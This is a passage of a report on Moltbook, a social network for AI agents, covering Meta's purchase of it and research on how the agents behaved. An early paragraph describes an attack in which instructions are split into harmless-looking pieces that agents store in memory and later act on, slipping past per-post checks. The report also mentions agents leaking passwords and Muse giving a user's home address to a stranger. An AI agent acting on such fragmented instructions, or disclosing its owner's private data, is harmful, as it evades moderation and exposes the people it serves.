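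Apart from his warning to be careful, Schlicht said little about risk on TBPN. When a host asked whether AI safety people had contacted him, the other host answered that it was "all VCs" (venture capitalists) and that the safety people were asleep. Schlicht joked that he was in a bunker, "locking everybody out". A summary published with one transcript of the interview attributes the remark about safety people to him, but the transcript attributes it to the host. When asked whether anyone had pressured him to turn Moltbook off, Schlicht said nobody had come to his house yet.

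A host raised the question of privacy, describing an agent that helps its owner with taxes and then mentions the owner's income in a post. Schlicht called the issue "super, super, super important" and said he was working on it. He thought bots were now smart enough that they mostly wouldn't leak such things on their own. To catch the rest, he planned "a protection layer that checks things before they get posted", like the moderation other social networks use for text and images.

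Such a check could catch passwords and card numbers, and the exposed database had already shown that agents shared passwords. It would be less useful against malicious instructions. Platformer quotes researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who warned that an attacker could split instructions into pieces that each look harmless. OpenClaw keeps a lasting memory in text files, so an agent could save the pieces at different times and act on them once it had them all. A check that examines one post at a time would probably let every piece through.

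Ordinary things that owners tell their agents in confidence are even harder to protect. Schlicht wanted agents to draw on what they had learned from their owners, because he thought this made their posts interesting. But a filter on Moltbook's server can't identify which of those things an owner would want kept private. If an agent writes that its owner is thinking of changing jobs, nothing in the post shows whether the owner's boss already knows.

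## March to December 2026: Meta's purchase, falling activity and what became of the aims

Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, six weeks after the site opened. It did not disclose the price. Schlicht, who had named his agent after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was to join the company. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* gave 16 March as his expected first day at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI research unit that Alexandr Wang runs.

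Meta also hired Ben Parr. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) calls him Schlicht's business partner. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls him a co-founder of the site but does not describe what he did there.

Without a known price, it is hard to tell whether Meta wanted the site or mainly the two people. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had said in February that he did not find Moltbook particularly interesting. That same month, OpenAI had hired Steinberger and left OpenClaw as an open-source project, showing that a company could hire the person behind a popular agent project without buying the project.

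Schlicht appears to have said nothing substantial in public about Moltbook since he joined Meta. The evidence on what became of his plans comes from Meta's statements and from researchers who kept collecting the site's data.

### A directory of agents and their owners

Meta's statement praised the team's "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory". Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, reportedly described "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". This quote comes second-hand from *Follow-up*, a post on the forum of LangChain, which makes software for building agents. The post promotes a rival registry, so its author had a reason to choose the quote, but the quote is consistent with Meta's statement.

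This is close to the central identity Schlicht had described in February, a login that other sites could accept. Those sites would need to look up an agent's owner in Moltbook's records. Moltbook already had a list of claimed agents and their owners' X accounts, which seems to be what Meta meant by a "directory". Letting other sites use that list would require separate login software, and it is unclear whether Moltbook ever finished it. Neither The Next Web nor the Associated Press mentions any outside service that accepted Moltbook accounts.

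The rule of one bot per X account, which seems to have held for the first 17,000 or so owners, was still holding by the time of the sale. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 108,490 agent profiles up to 9 March and found 106,916 different X accounts attached to them, only eight of which had more than one agent.

It is less clear how much these X accounts reveal about their owners. About 71% had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers. Some owners probably don't use X much, but others may have opened an account only to claim an agent, and a stranger can learn very little from such an account about who is responsible. Any site that relied on a Moltbook login would have had the same weakness.

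The number of claimed agents roughly doubled in the seven weeks after the sale and then almost stopped growing. The homepage showed 204,940 "human-verified" agents on 29 April and 206,839 on 6 June, an increase of about 50 a day. It also showed 2,895,874 registered agents on 6 June, so about 7% had a confirmed owner, compared with about 1% in early February.

### Eight months of activity

According to Particle.news' *Meta Acquires Moltbook, the AI‑Agent Social Network, Bringing Founders to Superintelligence Labs*, which summarizes an Axios report, an internal Meta post indicated that people could keep using Moltbook, though perhaps only temporarily. Agents were still posting in October, and the site was apparently still open in early December.

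De Marzo and colleagues have followed Moltbook the longest. The October revision of their study covers 27 January to 6 October and includes 4,189,979 posts, 19,617,496 comments and 184,909 active agents. The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch, then fell more than tenfold. By the end of that period, only a few tens of agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time.

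Output fell less than the number of active agents. In October, Moltbook was still getting about 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day. Fewer than 12,400 agents were active in a week, so they averaged at least five or six posts each.

Gaps in the data can't explain the fall. From June, the researchers' crawler, the program that copied the site's posts, caught about 85% of new posts, and missing the other 15% would not make a stable population look a tenth of its size. The total of 19.6 million comments overstates the amount of discussion, because about half of the comments the researchers stored were in 33,578 threads that spam bots had flooded. The researchers identified these threads, which made up less than 1% of all posts, by their duplicated comments and small number of authors, and left them out of the analysis.

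De Marzo and colleagues also say that the active agents they counted make up about 12% of registered accounts. They divide a count that runs to October by the early February total of 1.5 million accounts. Using the June total gives 6.4%, and the share would be slightly lower if registrations continued after June.

### How Moltbook resembles Reddit

De Marzo and colleagues compared these data with earlier studies of human platforms, and much of the pattern is familiar. A few posts attract enormous discussions while most attract little or nothing. Among posts with at least 100 comments, the number of posts of a given size falls roughly as the size raised to the power −2.22. Posts with 1,000 comments are therefore about 166 times as rare as posts with 100. Studies of Reddit put the exponent between 1.7 and 1.9. At 1.8, the larger posts would be about 63 times as rare. Huge discussions are thus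 somewhat rarer on Moltbook, but the general shape is similar. (Over the whole eight months, another curve, the lognormal, fits better than this simple rule.)

Interest in a post also fades much as it does among people. A ten-hour-old post gets new comments at about a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post, which is close to what an earlier study found on Twitter. The researchers checked posts from the 15th of each month from February to August and found nearly the same pattern each time.

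Moltbook differs most clearly from Reddit in its votes. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether large discussions drew more downvotes, whether voting stopped earlier than commenting, whether the author's standing mattered, and whether agents were commenting to argue. None explained the gap; downvotes, for example, made up only 0.31% of votes.

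Reply chains also stayed short as discussions grew. In discussions with 25 to 99 comments, the longest chain was typically three comments long and rarely more than seven.

### Posts without conversations

Similar totals don't show that the agents were talking to each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at this more directly, using 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. They examined whether comments led to conversation, votes picked out good posts, and forums kept to a subject, as they are meant to on a social network. They concluded that Moltbook had the form of social media without its function.

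They found that about 60% of posts got no comments. When comments did come, they arrived after a median of 55 seconds. But in 85.6% of threads with comments, nobody replied to any comment, and 91.4% of post authors never wrote in their own threads. On Reddit, according to an estimate they cite, authors take part in 30–40% of their threads.

The 85.6% figure needs some care because a thread with a single comment can't contain a reply to a comment, and the crawler missed some nested replies. De Marzo and colleagues left out the smallest threads when they studied reply chains, and found that only 13.2% were completely flat. So agents sometimes answered each other in the busier threads, though rarely at length.

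Holtz had found the same weakness in the first three and a half days, when 93.5% of comments received no reply. He also found that if one agent had replied to another, there was about a 20% chance that the other had ever replied to it. Zerhoudi and colleagues put this figure at only 3.3% over 40 days. A likely reason is that two agents were less likely to meet again once tens of thousands of others had joined. Both figures are low compared with the 30–60% or more that the researchers cite for human communities. Zerhoudi and colleagues also cite 22% for Twitter, but that figure measures mutual follows rather than replies.

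The comments often had little to do with the posts. A language model trained to recognize arguments detected no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases, and disagreement in 0.01%. This is weaker evidence than the reply counts, because a friendly or funny comment can be a good answer without supporting or disputing anything.

The submolts were not much more coherent. Of the 863 with at least ten posts, 92.5% mixed nearly every topic, and m/travel had no posts about travel. One submolt, m/general, held 63.4% of all posts, probably largely because every sample posting command in Moltbook's instructions used "general" as the destination. Automated messages for creating crypto tokens made up almost two thirds of the posts there.

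### What the agents did when Moltbook changed its instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of this behavior to Moltbook's instruction files. They measured what followed each of the six changes they had found:

| Date | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
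| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 33 to 4 |
| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in m/general | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Math puzzle for new posts, and looser rules on following other agents | Daily posts rose 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8% to 16% |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist | Daily posts fell 48% |

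The change of 5 February made the schedule match what Schlicht had told NBC News six days earlier. It also made the site less sociable, because agents posted faster than others commented. The lobster-themed puzzle did not keep spam out, although looser following rules began the same day and may account for some of the increase in spam.

The limits on new agents are good evidence for the researchers' view that hard limits work. Their view that agents follow gentle advice once it becomes an explicit step has weaker support. The March checklist told agents to upvote every post or comment they enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell slightly. The checklist also made replying to comments on their own posts the agents' first priority, but they did not return to their threads more often. Four days of data may be too few to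 judge the new checklist, but explicit steps clearly did not guarantee much change in behavior.

### Did the agents influence each other?

Agents might have learned from each other without replying. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested this by checking whether an agent's posts became closer in meaning to another post after the agent commented on it. On average they did not, and the results were much the same when the researchers used random posts from the same day instead. Agents also did not respond to votes by writing more like their own popular posts or less like their unpopular ones.

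The test works only for agents with enough posts to compare before and after, so it provides little evidence about occasional visitors. But frequent posters have the most opportunity to be influenced.

The same researchers found that the most influential agents changed from day to day, which matters for Schlicht's idea that a bot could become famous and make its owner famous. When the researchers asked on Moltbook which users and posts were important, the agents did not agree on any, and some of those they named did not exist.

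Some evidence suggests that separate communities formed later. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 42 of the busier submolts over 100 days and found that their vocabularies grew further apart. This is compatible with the jumble Zerhoudi and colleagues saw, because their study stopped in early March and included hundreds of much smaller forums. The agents who stayed longest did not grow more alike. The submolts became distinct because newcomers already wrote similarly to the members of the forum they joined, and because agents who fitted in stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks on average compared with 3.4.

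The simplest explanation is that an agent interested in cryptocurrency posts in a cryptocurrency forum. The researchers tried to rule this out by showing that agents' profile descriptions predict little about how well their first posts fit the forum. This is not very convincing, because Zerhoudi and colleagues had found that the descriptions have little to do with what agents post. The owners' prompts would be a better test, but they aren't in the data.

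Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, asked whether the agents developed a shared language. Some words spread. More than 500 agents in over 80 submolts used "crustafarian", the name for a follower of a religion that agents had founded. To see whether meanings settled, the researchers tracked which other words each word appeared with from week to week. By this measure, meanings shifted about twice as much on Moltbook as on Reddit.

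They also checked whether the size of a word's shift in one week helped predict its shift the next, which they take as a sign that a community remembers how it has used a word. The average correlation was about 0.17 on Moltbook and 0.31 on Reddit. Because Moltbook was only eight weeks old, they also tested the first eight weeks of r/vibecoding, a Reddit forum. Its correlation was statistically significant and Moltbook's was not, which they take as a sign that age does not explain the gap between Moltbook and Reddit. But r/vibecoding's correlation was only 0.08, lower than Moltbook's, so age may still explain much of the gap.

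Lin and colleagues suggest that word meanings don't settle because nothing on Moltbook changes the underlying language models. That is probably part of the reason, but OpenClaw agents keep lasting notes in text files, so they could in principle remember how others used a word.

### How both findings can be true

Moltbook's likeness to Reddit is compatible with its lack of conversation. Suppose 1,000 agents wake at different times, fetch the top of the feed, comment on the first post they see and leave. A few posts collect hundreds of comments and the rest collect none. As newer posts push an old one down the feed, fewer agents see it and it stops getting comments. Since nearly everyone has replied to the same few authors, any two agents are only a few steps apart in the network of replies. These statistics closely resemble a human forum's, even though no agent in the example has read another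 agent's comment.

Holtz found that agents in the first days were on average only 2.91 steps apart, but he notes that networks with no social life can have equally short paths, so the figure does not by itself show a close-knit community. De Marzo and colleagues think that agents follow majorities and are drawn to content that is already popular. An agent can do that without paying attention to what anyone in particular has said.

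Agents had real exchanges on Moltbook, and several thousand were probably still using it in October. They were a lasting population but much less clearly a lasting community, because few agents replied to each other more than briefly and there is little sign that they changed each other. So Clark's description of Moltbook as an "agent ecology" fits the number of agents better than their effect on one another.

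### Zuckerberg's network of Muse agents

Meta has since announced a much larger plan for connecting agents. In early September it released Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States and Canada. On an earnings call on 21 October, Zuckerberg said he wanted Muse to serve billions of people and to create "a large-scale Muse network as quickly as possible". Yildirim (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* that more than 10 million people had already set up a Muse agent. That figure is more comparable to Moltbook's count of registered agents than to its count of active ones, because it may include agents that were never used.

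The plan resembles Schlicht's "parallel universe", in which every person has a bot and the bots meet each other. But Schlicht was mostly interested in what the bots would do after work, and he wanted people to watch. Zuckerberg wants the agents to "get more done for people and businesses by working together". The most common use of Muse so far is shopping.

Schlicht and Parr were due to start at Meta almost six months before Muse came out, so they could have worked on it. But Yildirim mentions neither them nor Moltbook, and there is no good evidence that the network grew out of their site.

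A network like this would need a way for agents to identify each other's owners, which Schlicht's identity plan was meant to provide. It would also need rules on what agents may tell each other. Yildirim notes that Meta has not made clear how the agents would collaborate, and that this raises questions about data sharing. Muse has reportedly given one user's home address to a stranger, the kind of leak Schlicht's planned filter was meant to stop on Moltbook.
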